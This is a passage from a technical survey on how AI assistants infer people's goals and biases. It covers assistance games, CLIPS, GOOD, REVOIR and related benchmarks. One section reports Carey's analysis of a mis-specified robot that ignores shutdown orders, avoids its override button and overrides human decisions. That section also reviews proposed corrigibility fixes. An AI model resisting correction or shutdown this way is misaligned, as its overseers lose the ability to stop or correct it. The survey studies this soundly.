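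The imitation model predicted single actions well but built too slowly. A small error can put it in a situation that no recorded player encountered, where it is more likely to make another error. Adding search corrected this by letting the model return to useful work. The resulting speed closely matched that of humans, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the model. They tried several settings for how strongly the search should follow the imitation model, and chose one that balanced accurate prediction against a realistic pace.

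They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the reward-maximising models produced the worst. In the small cooking games of Malik and colleagues, a wrong assumption about the human had usually reduced the robot's performance only slightly. The effect seems to be larger in a long task, where an assistant trained with a builder who finishes in five minutes has few chances to practise helping.

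### Why behaviour does not reveal the goal by itself

For the recordings, Laidlaw and colleagues gave each person a design and displayed it as a transparent blueprint. They therefore knew the goal behind every action and could study how people pursue a goal separately from what the goal is. Everyday behaviour lacks this advantage. If an assistant sees a stranger leave a gap in a wall, it may not know whether she wants a window there or missed a block.

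Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can settle such questions without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

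For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One example is a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. So even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward function. Many other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless or disappear when the observer watches the person in more environments, but this one remains.

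The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner always produces this behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, so every mistake is intentional.
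- She hates everything she does, and her planner always picks the worst action.

Any explanation that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and these three contain very little else. A reasonable explanation must also specify things like which gaps are mistakes and how strongly each bias affects her, so it is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. They do prove that simplicity cannot rule out a person who pursues the exact opposite goal as badly as possible, because reversing both the planner and the reward function barely changes the explanation's length. All of this assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, since an artificial language could make any chosen explanation the shortest.

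But people infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and an assistant needs some of them too. The theorem shows that no amount of data makes such assumptions unnecessary, but it doesn't show that inferring goals is hopeless.

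### Assumptions that let an assistant proceed

According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a method can either assume how people turn goals into actions or learn this from data. Assuming is easier, but a wrong assumption can lead to harmful mistakes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that assumes people overvalue immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

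Some errors in the assumed model matter much less than others. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), an error of any size in the Boltzmann model's β leaves the inferred ranking of outcomes unchanged, because the same behaviour fits a smaller β with proportionally larger rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about β. But for a wide class of models, even a tiny error in the assumptions about how much the person values the future, or how the world responds to her actions, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward will be close to the true one.

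These results apply to an observer who knows the person's whole policy. An assistant that has seen only one or two actions can still make mistakes if it uses the wrong β, as in the example of the cook's knife.

To learn the planner from data instead, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because pursuing the opposite goal as badly as possible is also a consistent way of planning. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the person's true goal in some of the tasks, as in the Minecraft recordings, or that the person is close to optimal.

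They tested both with simulated people moving through grids with good and bad squares. Some of these people were overconfident, some too cautious, and others short-sighted or easily tempted by nearby rewards. A neural network learned how they planned, and the experimenters measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

| Assumption about the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
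|---|---|
| always optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| learned, starting from near-optimal behaviour | 86.4% |
| learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| learned without either further assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With a suitable assumption, learning did better on average than using a fixed model of the person. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting losses were larger than the gains from learning the biases. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner recovered goals worth 98 percent of the maximum, compared with 87 percent for the network trained on known goals. The exact planner also did well with most of the biased people as long as they behaved consistently, but its score fell to 9 percent with a Boltzmann-rational person. Shah and colleagues recommend combining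 what psychologists know about biases with some flexibility to learn from data.

A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a dangerous hole whatever she wants, so an observer learns nothing about her preferences. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the reward she prefers. An assistant can use this evidence only if it knows she is optimistic. If it thought she was being careful, it would conclude that she wanted the reward enough to accept the risk.

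### Inferring goals and biases by giving advice

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski, takes an approach close to the middle course. Their assistant keeps a joint belief over a person's goal and biases. It knows in advance what kinds of bias she might have, but not whether or how strongly she has them. It suggests one action at a time instead of acting itself, and the person decides what to do.

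In their model, the person first picks an action a herself, using a Boltzmann rule. She then compares it with the suggestion a′ and switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · (Q(a′) − Q(a)))),

where Q is the value of each action as she sees it. Most biases enter through Q, because she may misjudge the problem. The assistant plans by drawing a possible person from its belief, with a particular goal and particular biases, and simulating how she would respond to a series of suggestions. It repeats this many times with different possible people. A suggestion that some of them would accept and others would reject is also worth something for what it reveals.

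One test involved planning a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half of the simulated travellers had an anchoring bias and refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If a traveller rejects the assistant's suggestion of a museum two kilometres away, she may dislike museums, or the museum may be too far from her route.

Suppose the prior probability that a traveller likes museums is one half, as is the probability that she has the bias. Without the bias, she would accept a museum 90 percent of the time if she likes museums and 10 percent if she doesn't. After she declines one, an assistant that ignores the bias would lower its belief that she likes museums from 50 to 10 percent, while one that allows for the bias would lower it only to 37 percent. If the second assistant then suggests a museum 300 metres away and she accepts, its belief that she likes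 museums rises to 84 percent, and its belief that she has the bias rises to 85 percent. Neither reply is conclusive alone, but together they fit the explanation that she likes museums and has the bias much better than the others.

In 75 simulated trips, travellers with this assistant had significantly better plans than those with any of the alternatives once they had taken 18 actions. The alternatives included learning the goal first and then planning the trip automatically. The assistant also did better than versions that assumed every traveller had the bias or that none did, but only after 11 actions.

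Another test involved managing the stock of three products over 50 rounds. The simulated managers were optimistic or pessimistic about demand, so they tended to produce too much or too little.

| Help | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| none | 123.7 |
| automation that returns control when unsure | 163.1 |
| watching ten decisions, then full automation | 165.6 |
| advice and some automation | 175.0 |
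| advice only | 185.5 |
| automation that knows the true reward | 187.6 |

Advice did almost as well as automation with full knowledge of the goal. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of this to the person being able to refuse, since a suggestion based on a wrong inference usually does no damage. But advice takes more of the person's time. When they compared methods after the same number of human decisions, the version with some automation was ahead from the 19th decision until the 50th.

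These results come from simulated people who followed the same model of decision-making that the assistant used, so they do not show what happens when a person has a bias that is not on the assistant's list. The right to refuse advice also protects a person less if a bias makes her accept bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski add that an accurate model of a person's biases could help an assistant exploit them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person pursues her goals imperfectly, an assistant that can influence her directly can often score better by overriding her decisions than by respecting them.

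### When watching is not enough

Knowing the type of bias does not always make it detectable. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a person who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. Suppose two options succeed 50 and 80 percent of the time, but she mistakes half of all failures for successes. The options then seem to her to succeed 75 and 90 percent of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed at those rates. An observer who sees only her choices and does not know the true rates can never tell whether she is biased.

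Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. Someone convinced that an option is good discounts its failures and may stay with it indefinitely. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can expose this bias by making the option fail repeatedly, since only an unbiased person will give up on it. In their simulations, this took 16 rounds if the observer could also force the person to keep choosing the option, and 27 if the person chose freely. It is an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

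Few people would tolerate 16 failures in a row, and Biechy and colleagues say that real systems should never fabricate outcomes. Suggesting a nearer museum is also an experiment on the traveller, but it is honest and she can decline. It works because the assistant knows how far away each museum is and can suggest museums at different distances to see whether her answer changes.

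## An assistant that combines instructions with observed actions

People who work together usually say less than they mean because they expect the listener to work out the rest. Someone who has just put three plates on a table might say "Could you get the forks and knives?" without giving a number. The listener can tell from the plates that she needs three of each.

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant for such requests, called cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS). They tested it mainly on a puzzle game, Doors, Keys & Gems, in which a human player and an assistant move through a maze. The human wants one of four coloured gems, and only she knows which. Locked doors block the way, and each key opens a door of the same colour.

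In one problem, the human asks for a red key when the maze contains three. Taken literally, the request fits any of them. CLIPS infers from her moves and words that she is heading for the yellow gem, so it picks up the red key she needs to get there.

### Planning for two and saying part of the plan

CLIPS assumes that the human plans for both players. For each gem, it computes a joint plan that divides the work between her and the assistant. Joint actions follow the Boltzmann rule. CLIPS then assumes that she carries out her part and expects the assistant to carry out the rest. The assistant therefore doesn't need the levels of reasoning used in the block game.

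The human may also state part of the plan. CLIPS simulates the next few steps of each plan and picks out the steps worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. It assumes she mentions only a few of them, chosen at random, because long sentences take effort. Each selection becomes a formal command, for example "hand over key 2, which is red". A language model then estimates how likely a person is to phrase that command in the words she used.

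"Pass me the red key" is an equally good phrasing for all three red keys. The assistant can distinguish them because a plan for a given gem calls for some keys and not others, so the language model doesn't have to identify the one she means.

For each goal g and joint plan π, the new belief is

P(g, π | what happened) ∝ P(g, π) · Π P(aₜᴴ | sₜ, π) · P(uₜ | sₜ, π),

where aₜᴴ is her action at step t and uₜ is what she said, if anything. The example below uses invented probabilities and gives each gem the same prior. Her route fits the yellow and red gems, while her request fits the yellow and blue ones.

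| Gem | Probability of her moves | Probability of her words | Belief from moves | Belief from words | Belief from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| blue | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| red | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| green | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Neither source of evidence alone raises any gem above one half, but together they point clearly to yellow.

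The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions, although the joint plan covers them. If the assistant counted them as evidence, it could stand still for a while and then conclude from its own inaction that the human must want a gem she can get without help.

Finally, the assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected cost of finishing the task, averaged over all goals and plans in its belief. This is the shortcut Fern and colleagues used, with costs in place of values. Averaging lets the assistant help before it is sure of the goal. When the human asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. When she asks for one red key but her route needs two, it brings both.

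### How CLIPS performed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the maze game and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulated household with tasks such as setting the table. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the instructions or only the actions, and with an assistant that interpreted instructions literally. In the maze game, they also compared it with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. Plan lengths in the table are relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26 percent longer.

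| Method | Belief in true goal, maze | Plan length, maze | Belief in true goal, household | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal, most efficient reading | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – | – | – |

No method could score 1, because several goals remain possible in some problems. With four gems, random guessing would score 0.25, so GPT-4V did barely better than chance.

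The 100 human raters, all in the United States, each judged 15 of the maze problems. They said which gems the player might want and which keys or doors the assistant should deal with. CLIPS's goal inferences correlated with their average ratings at 0.93, and its choices of help at 0.96. GPT-4V's correlations were 0.10 and 0.11.

The agreement with human raters is the most persuasive of these results, because the raters knew nothing about joint plans. The plan lengths are weaker evidence, because they come from a simulated human who followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also designed the problems to include ambiguous requests, and they fixed the assistant's belief once the human had spoken, so the moves-only version could not learn from what she did next.

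### What newer language models can do

The comparison with GPT-4V is now out of date. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on 30 two-player mazes from the same game. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's at only 0.36, but those of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, correlated at 0.81. o3 therefore agreed with people about as well as one half of the human participants agreed with the other half (0.73).

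Ying and colleagues also built LIRAS, a successor to CLIPS. A language model reads the rules and the picture and writes a formal model of the game, and a Bayesian program then does the inference. LIRAS scored 0.78 using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that scored only 0.11 on its own. When Gemini received the formal model but had to do the inference itself, it scored 0.53. Gemini therefore had difficulty with both reading the picture and weighing the evidence.

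The separate inference program mattered more when the rules were unusual. In one single-player version, a key could open every door of its colour instead of just one. o3's judgments had a correlation of 0.52 with people's in this version, while the correlation for LIRAS stayed at 0.75. In one maze, the new rule made two gems about equally likely to be the goal. Judgments from people and LIRAS reflected this, but o3 still rated one gem as more likely.

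Some newer models also struggle to use a long series of actions. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models a written list of actions and asked which of several goals the actions served. They compared the models with a symbolic method that counts landmarks, the actions that every plan for a goal must include. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the method ranked highest.

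| Method | Correct with 10% of actions | Goals named | Correct with all actions | Goals named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 1.3 | 99% | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 67% | 4.9 | 97% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 4.6 | 79% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 4.1 | 45% | 1.8 |

The models' early scores make them look better than they were, because they named so many goals. Surprisingly, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, did worse than the small open-weight GPT-OSS. The prompt required scores before any explanation, and GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200 tokens per problem, compared with roughly 7,000 to 11,000 for GPT-OSS. The gap may therefore reflect how long each model reasoned more than how capable it was.

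Newer models need less help interpreting language. In the block-building experiment of Bila and colleagues, versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini filled in omitted details from context without being given examples. They were slower to stop doing this when the speaker's omissions were misleading. Even when feedback suggested that the natural guess was probably wrong, Claude made it 92 percent of the time, GPT 79 percent and Gemini 70 percent.

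### Helping without words

Sometimes the assistant can only observe actions, for example when a robot can't keep interrupting a person who is concentrating on a job. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) studied this case in a similar world of rooms, keys and doors. A simulated actor heads for one of two to six possible rooms, and a helper watches and decides what to do.

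The helper updates its belief by checking how far the actor's path departs from the shortest route to each possible next subtask, such as picking up a particular key. It then scores every subtask c that it could do itself:

expected payoff of c = Σ P(g | observations) · (steps that c would save if the goal were g).

Picking up a key saves no steps by itself, so the helper assigns it the value of the first useful action it makes possible, usually opening a door. The helper then starts on the subtask with the highest value and repeats the calculation as the actor moves.

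In one example, the actor would need 17 steps to reach the red goal alone and 11 if the helper opens a blue door. Suppose the actor might instead want a green goal, for which opening a red door would save 8 steps. If the helper considers both goals equally likely, opening the red door saves an average of 4 steps and opening the blue door saves 3. Once the actor's moves raise the helper's belief in the red goal to 0.8, the blue door saves an average of 4.8 steps and the red door only 1.6. The helper switches from the red door to the blue door as soon as that belief passes 0.57, without ever having to decide that it knows the goal.

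Shen and colleagues compared this helper with simpler ones on 500 problems. Without help, the actor needed 40 steps on average.

| Helper | Average steps saved |
|---|---|
| takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 4.1 |
| treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 10.1 |
| commits to the likeliest goal after six actions | 9.9 |
| commits once its belief passes a threshold | 12.0 |
| keeps updating and never commits | 13.7 |

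Most of the benefit came from choosing doors that are useful for many goals. A helper that learned nothing about the goal still achieved about three quarters of the best result, and one that committed after six actions did no better. Waiting for a threshold worked as well as continuous updating when there were two goals, but less well with three or more, because the shortest way to one room often leads past another.

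The best helper saved no steps in about a third of the problems, even though it could walk through walls. Its lead over the helper that ignored the goal also shrank when the actor behaved erratically. When half of the actor's moves were random, the journey took 144 steps without a helper, 78 with the helper that ignored the goal and 76 with the best helper.

### Goals that are not on the list

CLIPS chooses among four gems, and Shen and colleagues' helper chooses among at most six rooms. An assistant that shops for groceries can't start with a complete list of possibilities, because nobody can write down every combination of allergies, tastes and budgets in advance.

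Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to this situation. They replace the single fixed goal θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. A customer might begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine it to "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and add "don't buy dairy" when the assistant asks whether there is anything else. Goals are removed from the set once the items are in the cart. One weakness of this reward is that it gives an allergy no more weight than a favourite flavour.

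Their assistant, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), keeps its candidate goals as sentences. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new sets of goals or revises old ones. In one version, the model then compares pairs of sets and says which is more likely given what the customer has said. A clear win earns a set two points, and a tie gives both sets one point for or against, depending on whether the model finds both likely or both unlikely. The estimated win rate is

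(points for + 1) / (points for + points against + 2).

GOOD acts on a set when this rate is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02, and it discards sets that keep losing. Three clear wins and no losses are enough, since they give a rate of 0.875. The rate measures how often the language model prefers one description to others, not the probability that the description is right, so the best candidate can pass even if every candidate misses something important.

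Ma and colleagues tested GOOD with ten invented grocery customers, such as a marketing manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake. They also tested it with four people who wanted a simulated household robot to prepare breakfast or tidy a desk. GPT-4o-mini played the customers and also wrote the assistant's questions. The baseline used the whole conversation to choose its actions but didn't keep a list of goals. Human judges rated the results, and their ratings are shown here as percentages of the maximum score.

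| Assistant | Groceries | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no goal list | 65 | 44 |
| GOOD, comparing pairs | 75 | 63 |
| GOOD, asking the model directly for the likeliest goals | 77 | 62 |

The improvement was larger in the robot task, where the baseline often got stuck repeating questions or useless actions as the conversation grew longer. However, a household task took about 14 minutes with the pairwise version, compared with 4 with the baseline. When Ma and colleagues used o4-mini, a reasoning model, one version of GOOD lost its advantage in the grocery task, while both versions still clearly outperformed the baseline with the robot. A language model assigned those last scores. Neither test involved real customers with their own goals.

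GOOD learns only from conversation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a method that combines an open-ended list of possible goals with observed actions. A simulated cook says vaguely what she wants, such as a sweet breakfast, and starts work. After each action, a language model revises a list of dishes she might be making. The robot then looks a few moves ahead and scores its own possible actions by how well they suit those dishes and her stated wishes.

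Without asking the cook questions, BALI made an average of 4.9 unnecessary moves per meal over 967 simulated meals, compared with 13.4 for GOOD and 11.8 for a method that ignored her words. Asking questions reduced the mistakes further. BALI's top guess at the dish was right in 57.5 percent of steps, hardly more often than GOOD's 56.7 percent. Its advantage therefore came more from choosing actions that made sense for several dishes at once than from identifying the dish.

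In the same experiment, BALI's mistakes fell from 4.9 with an open list of recipes to 1.9 when the robot knew the 30 possible recipes. A method that used only the human's actions made 2.1 mistakes with the complete list, so her instructions added little in that case. The two actions-only methods worked differently, however, so the comparison is rough.

### When a wrong model makes the assistant ignore correction

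A person whose goal is missing from the list can still tell the assistant to stop, but the assistant may not obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2017 that an assistant unsure of the human's goal has a reason to obey, because the order is evidence that continuing would be bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that this holds only if the assistant's model of the possible rewards is correct.

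In his example, a robot can take a risky or a safe action. The human's goal θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and she recommends an action, which the robot can ignore. A programmer's sign error makes one robot in ten calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ.

| Action | True value, θ = 0 | True value, θ = 1 | Faulty robot's value, θ = 0 | Faulty robot's value, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
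| risky | 2 | −50 | 2 | 54 |
| safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but it rates the risky action as better for either value of θ. If the human tells it to choose the safe action or shut down, it can only conclude that she made a mistake. In 5 percent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 brings the average outcome down to about −1, even if the human always gives the best orders.

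Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. If a player in the maze game wanted something other than the four gems, each correction could only shift CLIPS's belief from one gem to another. An open list of goals, such as GOOD's, makes this less likely, provided the language model eventually proposes the missing goal. An open list would not fix a sign error in how the assistant values the goals it already has.

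One fix is to program the robot to obey shutdown orders whatever it believes. In Carey's example, the human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that knows about the override will avoid any situation in which she could use it. A generous reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a working robot would then shut itself down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose once it reaches the button works if avoiding the button reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain.

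In another proposal, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey for a trial period while it checks how well it can predict the human's orders. If its predictions are poor, it goes on obeying. This would catch many cases of a missing goal, but Carey describes an error it would miss. If the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, the robot will predict the human's choices perfectly during the trial and then carry out the bad action forever.

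Carey suggested a small shutdown module that can override everything else and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thought such a design was feasible within assistance games but did not provide one.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if certain conditions hold, including that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything she has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee all the usual requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class, including those where the agent can tamper with its own reward. It instead proposes giving the agent several separate rewards in a strict order of priority,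 with safety above the task, so that no error in the task reward can outweigh an order to shut down. The designer still has to get the safety rewards right, but they are the same for every task and don't depend on guessing what a particular person wants.

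## A language-model assistant that weighs asking against acting

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask before it acts, or it can act and see whether she corrects it. Both take some of her time, and a wrong action may also do damage. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that estimates before each reply which option is better. The assistant, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), runs on an ordinary language model without extra training.

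Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat the conversation as an assistance game. The state consists of the outside world and everything the user and assistant have said so far. The user starts with a request, and the assistant then either asks a question or acts, which includes answering. The user's intent θ is a description in ordinary language. When the conversation ends, both partners receive a reward for how well the result suits θ, minus penalties for reading questions, writing replies and putting up with wrong actions. The user can set these penalties.

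The game has two versions. In one, the conversation ends as soon as the assistant acts, as earlier work on clarification generally assumed. In the other, the user decides when the conversation ends, so she can correct the assistant and let it try again.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a user has two colleagues called Alex and writes "send the report to Alex". The assistant assigns probability 0.6 to her meaning the first and 0.4 to the second. Sending the report to the right person scores 1, sending it to the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1.

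| Situation | Ask first | Act first |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has only one attempt | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The user can correct a mistake at a cost of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 |
| The same, but a mistake also does harm worth 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 |

Every question carries a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for a correction applies only if the guess was wrong. If the two penalties are equal and mistakes are harmless, acting first is never worse than asking. In this example, acting first remains better until the harm from a mistake exceeds 0.15. With a harm of 0.5, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 83 percent sure which Alex she means.

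The value of information from the question changes in the same way. With only one attempt, the answer raises the expected result from 0.6 to 1, so it is worth 0.4. If the user can easily correct mistakes, the answer raises the expected result only from 0.96 to 1, so it is worth 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking. When mistakes do harm, the answer is worth 0.24.

An answer is useful only if it can change what the assistant does. If the assistant would send the report to the first Alex whatever the user replied, its expected reward before asking would still be 0.6. The same reasoning applies to any fixed action, because the beliefs the assistant might hold after her reply average out to its current belief. An assistant that chooses the best action after each possible reply does at least as well as one that always takes the same action, and it does better if different replies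 call for different actions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this well-known result, assuming that the assistant updates its belief correctly.

### Why reducing uncertainty is a different aim

Many assistants ask questions until they are confident enough, or choose the questions that reduce their uncertainty most. Neither rule considers how much the answers would improve the result. Suppose the assistant is now 90 percent sure which Alex the user means, but has no idea whether she wants the report as a PDF or a Word file. Choosing the wrong recipient would lower the value of the result by 1, and choosing the wrong format would lower it by 0.02. Asking about the format resolves more uncertainty (1 bit, compared with 0.47 for the recipient), so an assistant following the second rule would ask about that first. But knowing the recipient would improve the expected result by 0.1, compared with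 only 0.01 for the format.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that maximising information is a special case of their method. If they replace the task reward with the logarithm of the probability the assistant assigns to the true intent, the benefit of a question that carries no penalty is exactly the expected reduction in uncertainty. They also built this version, called REIGN, to compare it with REVOIR.

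*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the stakes should affect when an assistant stops asking questions. Its assistant asks a question only if the expected improvement in the outcome exceeds the penalty for asking. A correct answer earned 1 point in an animal guessing game and 10 in a diagnosis task, and each question subtracted 0.05. In one animal game, the assistant stopped at 55 percent confidence after eight questions and guessed correctly, while a rule that required 90 percent confidence needed 17 questions. In one diagnosis, the 90 percent rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the assistant asked several more and got it right.

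But the calculation depends on accurate beliefs. When a question cost 0.2, the assistant of Dong and colleagues averaged −0.96 points on these two tasks with one model, while never asking earned 0. With accurate beliefs, the rule should do at least as well on average as acting immediately, so the assistant must have overestimated how much it would learn by asking. The models' stated probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

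### How REVOIR estimates the two values

REVOIR uses a language model for nearly every part of the calculation. To answer an ambiguous question, it works as follows:

1. The model proposes up to five possible intents and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as the belief.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each intent. The weighted average is the immediate value of acting.
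3. If the user can make corrections, the model plays a user with each intent in turn and writes the correction she might give. It then updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. The model proposes five questions. For each one, it imagines the reply of a user with each intent and estimates the value of acting after that reply.
5. REVOIR subtracts the costs and compares the best question with acting immediately. It asks only if asking has the higher value. If the conversation continues, it starts again from the first step.

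When corrections are possible, REVOIR estimates the value of acting as

R + (1 − w) · Σ wₙ · (Rₙ − Cₙ).

R is the immediate value, w is the weight of the likeliest intent, and wₙ is the weight of intent n. Rₙ is the value of the second attempt after a correction from a user with that intent, and Cₙ is the penalty for the correction. The factor 1 − w approximates the probability that the user will correct the assistant. It is exact in the example of the two Alexes, where the formula gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. It works less well if one answer suits several intents. With five equally likely intents and an answer that suited all of them, REVOIR would still set the chance of a correction at 80 percent. It would then count most of the reward twice and overestimate the value of acting.

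In this task, the penalty for a message depends on its length. The user sets a budget for how many words she is willing to read and write per message. There is no penalty up to that budget, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget.

### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on questions from CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 queries that each have several possible meanings. One example asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed more than once. GPT-4o-mini played a user with one meaning in mind and scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

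The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. Each message could be at most 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to write a short thought before each action. The confidence-threshold method uses the same belief as REVOIR, but the assistant keeps asking questions until that belief is concentrated enough.

| Assistant | Questions, one attempt | Score, one attempt | Questions, corrections possible | Questions plus corrections | Score, corrections possible |
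|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| REIGN | 2.0 | 0.53 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| Confidence threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.49 | – | – | – |

The scores are close together. Even an assistant that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.62. With this model, REVOIR's advantage over ReAct was that it asked half as many questions for about the same score, though it processed four times as much text. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini, it also scored higher than ReAct.

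REVOIR was the only method that asked fewer questions when the user could correct it. The others asked more, although corrections gave them another way to learn the same thing. At the budget in the table, REVOIR's questions and corrections together slightly outnumbered the questions it asked when the user couldn't correct it, but at every larger budget the combined total was lower.

More reasoning did not help ordinary agents decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its scores improved only slightly and inconsistently. They found a similar trend with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, and inferred that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of considering whether they had understood the question.

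In one surprising exception to REVOIR's good results, Gemini answering directly with more than minimal reasoning beat every method that asked questions. It did this by covering several meanings at once. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. The result is partly due to the scoring, which did not penalise long answers. But for a factual question, a short list may well be more convenient than a conversation.

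Nine people from the researchers' university checked the simulated user and the scoring. They agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. But they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users might make fewer corrections. When people preferred one of two answers, that answer also had the better automatic score in 41 of 57 cases.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with a user who gave evasive answers, such as "Just go with your best guess", a fifth of the time. REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still performed well, even when the user was evasive most of the time.

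### Results on making breakfast

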